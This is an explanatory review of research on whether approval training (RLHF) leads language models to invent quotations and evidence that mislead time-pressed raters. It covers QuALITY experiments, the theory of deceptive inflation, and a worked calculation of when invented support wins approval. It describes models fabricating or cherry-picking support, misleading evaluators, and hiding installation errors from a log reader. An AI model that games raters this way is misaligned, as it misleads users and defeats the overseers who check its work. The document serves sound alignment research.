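# Does training on human approval teach language models to fabricate supporting evidence? The experiments

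## Approval training, raters who cannot check, and what counts as fabricated support

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its first training, on web text, a model will often continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further, partly on human opinion. People record which of the model's answers they approve of, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Approval training is a general name for this, whether the training raises a score from human raters or from a second model that imitates them. Its usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

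Training on human approval works well when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks for a polite email can see whether it is polite. But someone who asks why a character in a long story left home, and has three minutes and hasn't read the story, may have to go by whether the answer seems well supported. Training on this person's approval may therefore reward invented support, such as a quotation the author never wrote or a statistic that no study reported.

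### How RLHF works

The standard method of approval training comes from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and first had them write good answers to a range of prompts. The team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers, which produced an initial model that could follow instructions. They then added human approval in three steps.

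First, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt. Raters in other projects have slightly different tasks. Some mark a single answer as correct or incorrect. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether the accompanying quotation supported it, and then which of two answers they preferred.

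Second, the team fitted a reward model, a model that predicts human judgements. People are slow and expensive, and the last step needs far more scores than they could supply. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the most common kind of reward model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

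$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have the same score, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If the scores differ by one point, raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Truth affects the scores only through those choices, so if raters regularly preferred a certain kind of false answer, the reward model learns to score that kind of answer highly.

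Third, the language model trains against the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes these changes in small, limited steps. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the initial model, so the quantity that the algorithm pushes up is

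$$r(x,y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{trained}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{initial}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. No human needs to read anything at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for it without any human labels, although a team can always go back, collect fresh comparisons on the improved model and repeat the last two steps.

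RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The two other parts Lambert lists are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The latter suits tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Fabricated support is a more obvious danger where a person has to check the result because no program can.

### Correctness, human verdicts and the reward model's score

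*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reports the main human-subject experiment on this question, distinguishes three scores for a single answer. True correctness, $R^*$, is what developers would reward if they could easily determine it. In practice, careful readers with no time limit establish it, or a full suite of tests does for computer programs. The human verdict, $R^{\text{human}}$, is an individual rater's judgement, usually made under time pressure. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is what the algorithm maximises, and it normally comes from a reward model that imitates such verdicts.

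These scores can differ in two ways. First, a reward model imitates raters imperfectly, so training may produce text that the reward model overrates and people do not. One of Lambert's examples is a model that repeats rare tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) because an accident of the fitting made them score well. Anybody who read such an answer would reject it. Second, the human verdict can differ from the truth. This is more troublesome, because the misleading answer looks fine to the raters who are supposed to catch it. Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour of this sort "U-Sophistry" when it arises from training without the developers intending it.

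To measure how badly raters miss errors, researchers set the right answers aside and look only at the wrong ones:

$$\text{false approval rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that raters accept as correct}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The papers call the false approval rate the false positive rate. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and raters accept 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The false approval rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. This differs from the overall approval rate, which is 120 out of 200, or 60%. It also differs from the raters' error rate, which is 30%, because they wrongly rejected 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly accepted 40.

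A model that gets more questions right should win more approval overall, but its false approval rate need not change. However, if training changes which questions the model gets wrong, the new wrong answers may be easier or harder to judge than the old ones. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that both the initial model and the trained model answered wrongly. A low rate does not by itself prove that a rater is skilled, since a rater who rejected everything would score zero.

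### QuALITY, the usual test

These experiments need questions that have a known right answer but are hard for a hurried reader. Most of the experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of such questions. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens. Most are short stories, largely science fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

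Hired writers read each passage in full and wrote questions with four answer options. One group of people then answered the questions after reading the passage with no time limit, while another had 40 seconds to skim or search it and five more seconds to choose. The answer that counts as correct, called the gold label, is the majority vote of three or five untimed readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most untimed readers found ambiguous, which left 6,737. A subset called HARD contains the questions that most timed readers got wrong, about half of the total.

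When new readers answered a sample of 367 QuALITY questions, their majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on HARD questions. A few of the "wrong" answers in any experiment on QuALITY may therefore be defensible. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter filter, keeping only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly.

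The experiments usually cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the "best distractor", which is the wrong option that untimed readers found most tempting. A rater who tossed a coin would then accept half of the model's wrong answers, which is a useful baseline for any false approval rate on this dataset.

Experimenters also differ in how they stop the rater from checking. Wen and colleagues show raters the passage but give them three minutes. Khan and colleagues withhold the passage, so the judge sees only what the models write and quote. A rater with the passage could in principle search it for a suspicious quotation and discover that it isn't there, which a judge without the passage cannot do.

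### What counts as fabricated support

Fabricated support is a quotation, figure, source or detail that a model offers as evidence for an answer but that does not exist in the material the model attributes it to. The term is narrower than "hallucination", which commonly means any made-up content. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, count any information in a summary as hallucination if it is absent from the text being summarised. That would include an invented aside, which is not fabricated support because it doesn't serve as evidence.

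Imagine a story in which an engineer called Mara leaves a space station because her brother is ill. A model answers, wrongly, that Mara leaves because she fears the captain. It might defend that answer in any of these ways:

- Fabricated support: it quotes Mara as saying "I won't serve another day under that man", a line that appears nowhere in the story.
- Cherry-picking: it quotes a real line from an early page, where Mara calls the captain cruel, and omits the later scene in which they make peace.
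- Faulty inference: it reports accurately that Mara quarrelled with the captain on Monday and left on Tuesday, and concludes that the quarrel drove her out.
- No evidence: it asserts that Mara fears the captain and stops there.

All four answers are wrong and any of them might fool a rater, but only the made-up line is a fabrication. Researchers do not always distinguish these errors. Wen and colleagues discuss fabricated and cherry-picked evidence under one heading and causal fallacies under another. The difference matters because searching the source will expose an invented quotation but not a real one that misleads. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) recognised in *WebGPT* that their training method, in which raters judged answers by the attached references, gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing. Menick and colleagues constrained their model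 to quote its sources exactly, but they still warn that it can select misleading evidence.

The definition is not entirely clear-cut. A quotation with one wrong word does not match the source, but it may be a copying error rather than an invention. An invented event is fabricated support even if the model describes it without giving a quotation that could be checked. Correct answers can also come with fabricated support, so the number of fabrications is not the same as the number of wrong answers.

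Support is "fabricated" if the thing cited is not there, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone or has intentions at all. The "U" in U-Sophistry stands for "unintended", which refers to the developers' intentions, not the model's.

### Debate, consultancy, quote checks and best-of-N

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who invents something should expect the opponent to expose it.

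In a consultancy, one model argues for one answer before the same kind of judge, with no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

A quote check automatically tests whether a quotation appears word for word in the source and shows the judge the result. In their version, Khan and colleagues use a program to tag each quotation as verified or unverified, and they instruct the judge to trust only the verified ones.

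Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats both best-of-N and reinforcement learning as ways to optimise a reward model's score, but Lambert stresses that best-of-N leaves the underlying model unchanged.

### Three questions to keep apart

If the false approval rate rises after approval training, the trained model may be fabricating support more often, or about as often as before but more convincingly. Or raters may be accepting more wrong answers for some other reason, such as smoother prose, a more consistent argument or better cherry-picking.

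Invented numbers show how easily these can be confused. Take 100 wrong answers from the initial model, half of them with fabricated support, and let raters accept 60% of that half and 20% of the rest. Any one of three separate changes then lifts the false approval rate from 40% to 50%:

| | Wrong answers with fabricated support | Accepted among these | Accepted among the rest | False approval rate |
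|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40% |
| More frequent fabrication | 75 | 45 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 50% |
| More convincing fabrication | 50 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% |
| More approval for other reasons | 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% |

The last column alone cannot distinguish these cases. Counting invented claims before and after training would show whether fabrication has become more frequent. Finding out whether it has become more convincing requires comparing how often raters accept fabricated support from each model, then ruling out the effects of other changes in the same answers. Fabrication could even become more frequent without changing the false approval rate, if raters ignored the invented claims.

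## Why approval could reward invented support: the argument and tests of raters

Approval training can reward an invented quotation only if raters approve of the answer more because of it. The argument for expecting this is that raters like answers that look well supported, checking takes time, and an invented source looks just like a real one until somebody checks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis to test. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) more confidently describes fabrication as a structural consequence of RLHF, arguing that raters reward fluent answers and penalise "I don't know". However, DeVilling collected no data on raters, and the argument fails if raters check often enough or give no credit for support they haven't checked.

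### When invention pays

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer. If it offers no support, a rater approves with probability $p_0$. If it adds invented support and the rater doesn't check, the rater approves with probability $p_1$. If the rater checks and discovers the invention, approval falls to $p_2$. Let $c$ be the probability that the rater checks and discovers it. Invention then raises the model's expected approval when

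$$(1-c)\,p_1 + c\,p_2 > p_0$$

As long as exposure costs approval, so that $p_1 > p_2$, this rearranges to

$$c < c^* = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1 - p_2}$$

The numerator is what the model gains over a bare answer when its invention goes unchecked, and the denominator is what it loses when a check exposes the invention.

For illustration, let raters approve 40% of bare wrong answers, 60% of those with unchecked inventions and 10% of those with exposed ones. The break-even point $c^*$ is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. If raters catch a quarter of inventions, inventing earns 47.5% approval and pays. If they catch half, it earns 35% and doesn't. The break-even point is sensitive to the other numbers, which are equally made up here:

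| | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Invention pays if raters catch fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Support barely impresses raters | 40% | 45% | 10% | 14% |
| Raters are lenient about exposed inventions | 40% | 60% | 35% | 80% |
| Raters distrust support they haven't checked | 40% | 35% | 10% | (never pays) |

If exposure merely returns the rater to $p_0$, the model risks nothing by inventing, and invention pays at any catch rate below 100%.

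A time limit matters mainly because it lowers $c$. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of them invented, and the rater needs a minute to read the question and answer, then 40 seconds to look up each claim. In five minutes the rater can check six claims, so $c$ is 60% and inventing a claim lowers expected approval in the starting case. In three minutes the rater can check only three, so $c$ falls to 30% and inventing a claim raises expected approval. Padding the answer to twenty claims also lowers $c$, since three checks would then catch the invention only 15% of the time. Inventing more claims raises the risk of being caught. If two of the ten claims were invented, three checks would catch at least one of them 53% of the time.

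Time pressure could also raise or lower $p_1$, since some raters will go by appearances and others will reject whatever they can't confirm. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes that limiting the time for judgement has improved the quality of crowdsourced data in some contexts. An automatic quote check raises $c$ to nearly 100% for word-for-word quotations and takes none of the rater's time, but it cannot catch an invented event or figure.

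RLHF adds a complication, because most answers are scored by a reward model that doesn't check anything. Suppose raters check every quotation and approve 70% of answers with real quotations, 10% of answers with invented ones, and 40% of answers with none. If nine in ten quotations are real, raters approve 64% of answers with quotations on average. A reward model that can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones will learn roughly that average for both, so it will score an answer with an invented quotation well above an answer with none, even though no rater was fooled. This advantage would disappear once half the quotations were invented, but only if the developers collected fresh ratings and refitted the reward model. Naboulsi built a preference model from surface features of citations alone, and it gave higher scores to answers with more citations.

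### What theory proves about raters who see only part of what happened

Invented support would be an instance of reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If a system can adopt any policy (a rule, possibly random, for choosing what to do), then every informative proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable. With a finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxies are unhackable, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains in restating the results. Human approval is an imperfect proxy for correctness, so hacking it is possible in principle, but these theorems don't establish what form the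 hacking would take.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, get closer to the present question by modelling a rater who sees only part of what happened. Let $s$ be a complete sequence of events and $G(s)$ its true value. The rater sees an observation $o$, forms a belief about which sequences could have produced it, and judges by the average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\,[\,G(s')\,]$$

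When comparing two sequences, the rater tends to prefer the one with the higher $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the probability of that choice follows the same S-shaped curve that reward models use. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant. The policy that is optimal under this learned score maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of how good things look, instead of $J$, the average of how good they are.

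Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, the rater overestimates the trained policy by more on average, which makes it look better. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the trained policy by less, but the policy sacrifices actual performance to show its merits. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

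Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise appearances with a policy that maximises appearances but isn't truly optimal. The latter must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals average overestimation minus average underestimation:

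$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

The policy that looks best to raters appears better than the optimal policy but performs worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual performance must be larger. That gap can grow only if raters overestimate performance more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater somewhat suspects that the agent hid a failed installation, but may think it never tried to install the package. When this suspicion is low enough, hiding errors wins the most approval. The researchers simulated this with an artificial rater, and the agent switched from hiding errors to installing the package openly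 exactly where their calculation predicted.

Lang and colleagues also show that the gap vanishes if the rater reasons perfectly and knows the system's exact policy. Similarly, a rater who knew how often a model invents its quotations would discount them accordingly, which would lower $p_1$. Some people have begun to do this. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), several participants doubted that AI systems could reliably supply genuine sources after encountering fabricated or inaccessible links, although others held that "the more sources the better".

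The theorem describes the best policy given unlimited data, so it does not prove that RLHF makes language models fabricate. Real training stops well short of an optimum and usually includes a penalty for drifting from the initial model. The theorem also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues set aside systems that report on their own results, such as one that assures its owner that an investment is growing. An invented quotation is much like such a report, so applying the theorem to it would require counting the text of the answer as part of the state.

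Even then, the theorem wouldn't predict fabrication specifically, because cherry-picked passages can also make a rater overestimate an answer. A model might instead overjustify, for example by supporting a correct answer with more real quotations than anyone needs. The simulations used small artificial problems and no language model. But Lang and colleagues regard their simplified model of how raters choose as optimistic, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

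### Citations that do not support the answer

The most direct test of the premise is to add fake support to an answer, leave the rest unchanged and see whether judges like it better. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with fake references, using both human and model judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) later applied the same method only to language models acting as judges, adding book citations, website references and quotations from famous people. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) gave seven models prompts that paired true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation raised the models' hallucination rates, and fabricated citations attached to true claims raised them by 3 to 22 percentage points. These two model-only studies are relevant to training in which a model supplies the verdicts,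 but they are not evidence about people.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment on people, a randomised trial with 303 participants. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, others saw one or five. For some, the citations were random web addresses that the system had retrieved for other people's questions.

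Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, which may be right, but the gain is small. Their analysis also treats about ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Five citations did no better than one (average ratings of 8.17 and 8.10, against 7.73 for none).

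The trial is more informative about checking. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a "check" meant only moving the mouse over a citation to reveal its address. When people checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers without citations. In the break-even calculation, $c$ was therefore at most about 10% and $p_2$ was close to $p_0$, and both conditions favour invention. But people who check may already be more sceptical, and participants rated how much they trusted an answer, not whether it was correct.

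*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has far more data but no random assignment. Over seven weeks, members of the public put questions to pairs of anonymous chatbots with web search and could vote for the answer they preferred, which produced 12,652 votes on 13 models. Miroyan and colleagues fitted a model of the votes that included differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which means that an answer with a one-unit advantage on their normalised scale would win an otherwise even contest about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

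For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also fetched the cited pages and had a language model label whether each page supported the claim it was cited for. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27, so users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some of the irrelevant citations come close to fabricated support, because the model had made up a connection between the claim and a real page. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, perhaps because users noticed them or because there were too few to measure an effect.

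These figures are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been broader or more useful in ways the analysis missed. The votes are also preferences between two answers, often to questions without a single right answer, and only 19% of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The results fit the claim that raters credit support without checking it, but they can't establish the false approval rate.

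### Explanations of wrong answers

Two other experiments did record how often people accepted wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no style questions, with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to real, relevant sources. The team produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

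Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages that a search program had retrieved, and a third had a justification written by an AI. Irons and colleagues report overall acceptance and overall accuracy for each group, and together these imply the approximate false approval rates shown here:

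| Study | What came with the wrong answer | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 82.8% |
| | Real sources | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and real sources | 76.9% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | about 26% |
| | Retrieved passages | about 19% |
| | AI justification | about 60% |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation added only 4.6 percentage points to a rate that was already high, because they had picked questions that most people get wrong. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the AI justification accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. They also took less time over a correct judgement, 25 seconds compared with 46. However, the instructions had told them that a different AI would check the answer, which gave them a reason to defer to it beyond the details it offered,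 and they had no article to check it against. In an older and smaller experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), with 16 people in each condition, people shown a wrong AI explanation likewise judged claims less accurately than people shown no evidence.

Still, raters are not uniformly gullible. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison was not randomised, because the contradictions occurred on particular questions, but it suggests that bad detail can be less persuasive than no detail. Some participants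 also wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with retrieved passages accepted 64.7% of all answers although 70% were right, so if anything they were too strict.

Real sources helped people reject wrong answers, even though participants clicked on a source for only 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. If participants who didn't click agreed as often as participants did with bare answers, those who clicked must have agreed about 42% of the time. Using this as a rough value for $p_2$, with 78.2% for $p_0$ and 82.8% for $p_1$, gives a break-even point of about 11%. Explanations that raise agreement this little stop increasing approval once raters expose one in nine of them. For the much larger effect that Irons and colleagues found, the break-even point would be far higher.

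These experiments support part of the premise, since they show that people often credit support they have not checked, though the size of the effect varies widely by task. The explanations and irrelevant citations are only proxies for fabricated support, because the citations led to real pages and an explanation can mislead without inventing anything.

### Whether training would find the strategy

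The break-even calculation compares inventing support with giving a bare wrong answer, but training also compares invention with everything else the model writes, including correct answers. If raters approve 80% of correct answers (another made-up number), a model that can work out the correct answer gains more approval by giving it than by inventing support for a wrong one. Training is therefore most likely to favor invention on questions the model can't answer correctly.

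Support may also help true answers more than false ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 11 percentage points, from 67.2% to 78.2%, more than twice the gain for wrong answers. Irons and colleagues' figures imply the opposite. The group with the AI justification accepted about 98% of correct answers, compared with 91% for the group with the article, but the gap for wrong answers was about 33 points. The balance of incentives therefore depends on the task and on how many questions the model can answer correctly.

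Cherry-picking can win more approval than invention because searching the source doesn't expose it. Suppose a misleading but real passage gets 60% approval when raters don't check it and 50% when they find it in the source. If raters check a quarter of the time, cherry-picking gets 57.5% approval on average, compared with 47.5% for invention in the starting case. A model given the source might therefore learn to quote selectively. But when a model answers from memory, it has no text to select from, and inventing a quotation may be easier than recalling one.

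The model must also invent support during training before training can reinforce that behavior. An initial model that does so in one answer out of ten will produce many examples, but one that does so once in 100,000 answers will probably produce none in a run of 30,000. Fabrication could increase even if raters didn't favor it. If training makes a model quote more often, and the share of its quotations that are invented stays the same, the number of invented quotations rises.

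## The human-subject experiment on reading comprehension

To find out what approval training does to wrong answers, Wen and colleagues trained a model and had people judge its answers from before and after. They tested two tasks, answering QuALITY questions and writing computer programs, and published the work at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. In the QuALITY task, the model had to choose an answer and argue for it, which gave it many opportunities to invent supporting evidence.

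Wen and colleagues reasoned that if training made the model misleading, approval would rise more than correctness, and people would make more mistakes when judging the answers, particularly by accepting more wrong ones. These all measure approval and accuracy. The researchers also read some of the arguments to see how the arguments misled people, but they did not count the invented quotations or figures.

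### The initial model

Wen and colleagues started with LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. The base version only continues text, so they fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers and arguments that people had written for the debates run by Michael and colleagues. The resulting initial model could choose between two answers to a question and defend its choice in a paragraph or two, typically beginning "I think Answer B is right".

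Most of the people who wrote those debates were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. A model that imitates such arguments can learn to put text in quotation markers without any guarantee that the text is an exact quotation. Wen and colleagues do not describe checking their models' quotations against the story.

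One debater in each pair also had to defend the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those arguments from the 531 examples. If they included them, the initial model had practised defending wrong answers before approval training began. Both the initial and trained models would have had that practice, so it couldn't by itself explain a difference between them, but approval training may have built on it.

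### The two reward models

Wen and colleagues ran approval training twice from this starting point, each time with a different reward model.

They trained the task-specific reward model on human verdicts on QuALITY arguments from Khan and colleagues. Each of its 8,525 training examples consisted of a question, the two options, an answer and an argument for that answer, and the reward model learned to predict whether a judge would accept it. People wrote some of the arguments, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the others. Khan and colleagues report only 6,476 judgements in all. The number of examples may be larger because a judgement of a debate covers an argument on each side.

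The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, get answers from two different models and mark the better one. Companies use Arena ratings to evaluate and advertise their models, so this half of the experiment is closer to commercial practice. Its connection to the outcome is less obvious, because Arena users were comparing answers to all sorts of requests, not looking for the correct reading of a story.

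Training followed the standard procedure, using PPO to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's answers to 8,525 questions. None of the prompts included an instruction to deceive anyone.

### Who was short of time

A common misreading of this experiment is that the model learned from raters who had only three minutes to judge each answer. In fact, no model in it trained on live raters, and the three-minute limit applied only to the people who compared the models afterwards. Four groups of people contributed judgements, under quite different conditions:

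| Who judged | Could they read the passage? | Time limit | What their judgements were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' untimed readers | Yes | None | Setting the gold labels |
| Khan and colleagues' judges | No | None | Training the task-specific reward model |
| Chatbot Arena users | (No passage involved) | None | Training the general reward model |
| Wen and colleagues' evaluators | Yes | Three minutes | Comparing the models before and after training |

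The judges who supplied the task-specific labels were paid $35 an hour and had no time limit, but they couldn't look anything up in the story. The quote check flagged invented quotations, but the judges had almost no way to check whether an event or motive was invented except by asking the models questions or seeing what an opponent said.

The reward model lacked even the help the judges had. Its input was the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore learn that judges liked arguments with quotations, but it could not check whether the quotations were in the story.

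Arena users are closer to the hurried rater in popular accounts. They had no time limit, but Wen and colleagues describe them as mostly untrained and anonymous, and suggest that they might spend about a minute on a judgement.

The experiment tests whether a model that has learned to please a reward model becomes harder for other people to judge when they have the passage but little time to use it. It doesn't test what happens when developers put raters under time pressure during training. In some ways it is a more demanding test than that would be, because the model never received feedback from the evaluators. Whatever raised its score with the reward model also had to persuade people who could check its answers against the text. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that fooling people is harder for a model than fooling the reward model, because training gives it direct feedback only from the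 reward model.

### How the evaluators judged the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing platform Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each recruit practised on ten arguments. The researchers then dropped those who made too many mistakes, especially anyone who seemed to agree blindly with the model's arguments. This left 35 people. If anything, the screening should have made the group more sceptical than freelancers in general.

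Evaluators saw the question, the two options, the model's argument and the full passage on their screen. One question asked what a magazine article's author considered a drawback of the role emotion currently plays in politics. The model's argument mentioned a party leader who had cried during a conference speech. An evaluator could confirm the crying within seconds because the article opens with it, but had to read much more to check whether the author drew the conclusion that the model attributed to her.

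Three minutes is a short time for that. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of it, with no time left for the question and the argument. Pang and colleagues had told their untimed readers to expect to spend 45 to 55 minutes on an article and its questions. But three minutes is four times as long as their timed readers got, and an evaluator who found a quotation suspicious would know what to look for.

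Evaluators chose one of five responses: certain of one option (100% confidence), fairly confident of it (75%), not sure (50%), fairly confident of the other, or certain of the other. They also had to type a reason. Wen and colleagues counted a response as approval only if the evaluator put more than 50% on the model's answer, so "not sure" counted as a rejection. An evaluator who would have been unsure about the initial model's argument but was fairly confident in the trained model's therefore adds as much to the rise in approval as one who would have gone from certain rejection to certain acceptance.

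Participants earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Guessing at random between the two options would have earned $2.25 on average, so careful work paid only a little more.

Both models answered the same questions. Wen and colleagues assigned the answers to evaluators at random, did not reveal which model had written them, and never gave anyone the same question twice. Avoiding repeats kept evaluators from doing better on a second attempt because they already knew the passage. It also meant that different people judged the two models' answers to each question.

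The sample contained 250 questions. On 200 of them, the models were either both right or both wrong, with the two cases kept in balance. On the other 50, one model was right and the other wrong. The researchers reweighted the responses to correct for this selection and estimate approval, correctness and error rates for questions in general. For example, if the models differed in correctness on 30% of all questions (an invented figure), each of those 50 questions would count one and a half times, because they make up only 20% of the sample.

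### What happened to approval and accuracy

Approval rose in both training runs, and correctness did not rise with it:

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Little change | Down 1.8 points |
| Human approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% (up 15.6 points) | 40.8% → 48.2% (up 7.4 points) |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% (up 24.1 points) | 46.7% → 70.2% (up 23.5 points) |

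These changes are in percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes the main result as an increase "by 24.1%". In relative terms, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 59% after training with the task-specific reward model and by 50% after training with the general one.

The false approval rate covers only questions that both models got wrong. Each question had just two options, so both models must have picked the same wrong answer, and only their arguments for it differed. The arguments must therefore account for the rise in the rate, apart from chance and differences between the people who judged each answer.

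The restriction also explains why the initial model has two false approval rates, 41.0% and 46.7%. Both comparisons used the same initial model, but the set of questions that both models got wrong depends on which trained model it is compared with.

Evaluators judged wrong answers slightly better than chance before training and clearly worse than chance afterwards. With the task-specific reward model, their verdicts overall also became worse than chance, with 58.5% wrong. If about half of the trained model's answers were correct, evaluators accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

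A little arithmetic on the published figures reveals where the extra approval went. Let $A$ be the share of all answers that evaluators approve, $E$ the share they misjudge, and $C$ the share that are correct. Evaluators misjudge an answer either by accepting a wrong one or by failing to accept a right one, so

$$\text{wrong and accepted} = \frac{A + E - C}{2} \qquad \text{right and accepted} = \frac{A - E + C}{2}$$

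With the general reward model, $A$ rose by 9.4 points and $E$ by 7.4, while $C$ fell by 1.8. Out of every 100 answers, evaluators therefore accepted about 9.3 more wrong ones and only 0.1 more right ones.

If we treat correctness as unchanged, evaluators accepted about 10.8 more wrong answers and 4.8 fewer right ones per 100 answers with the task-specific reward model. A two-point change in correctness would move each figure by one point. Approval rose by only 6.0 points because the drop in accepted right answers offset part of the rise in accepted wrong ones.

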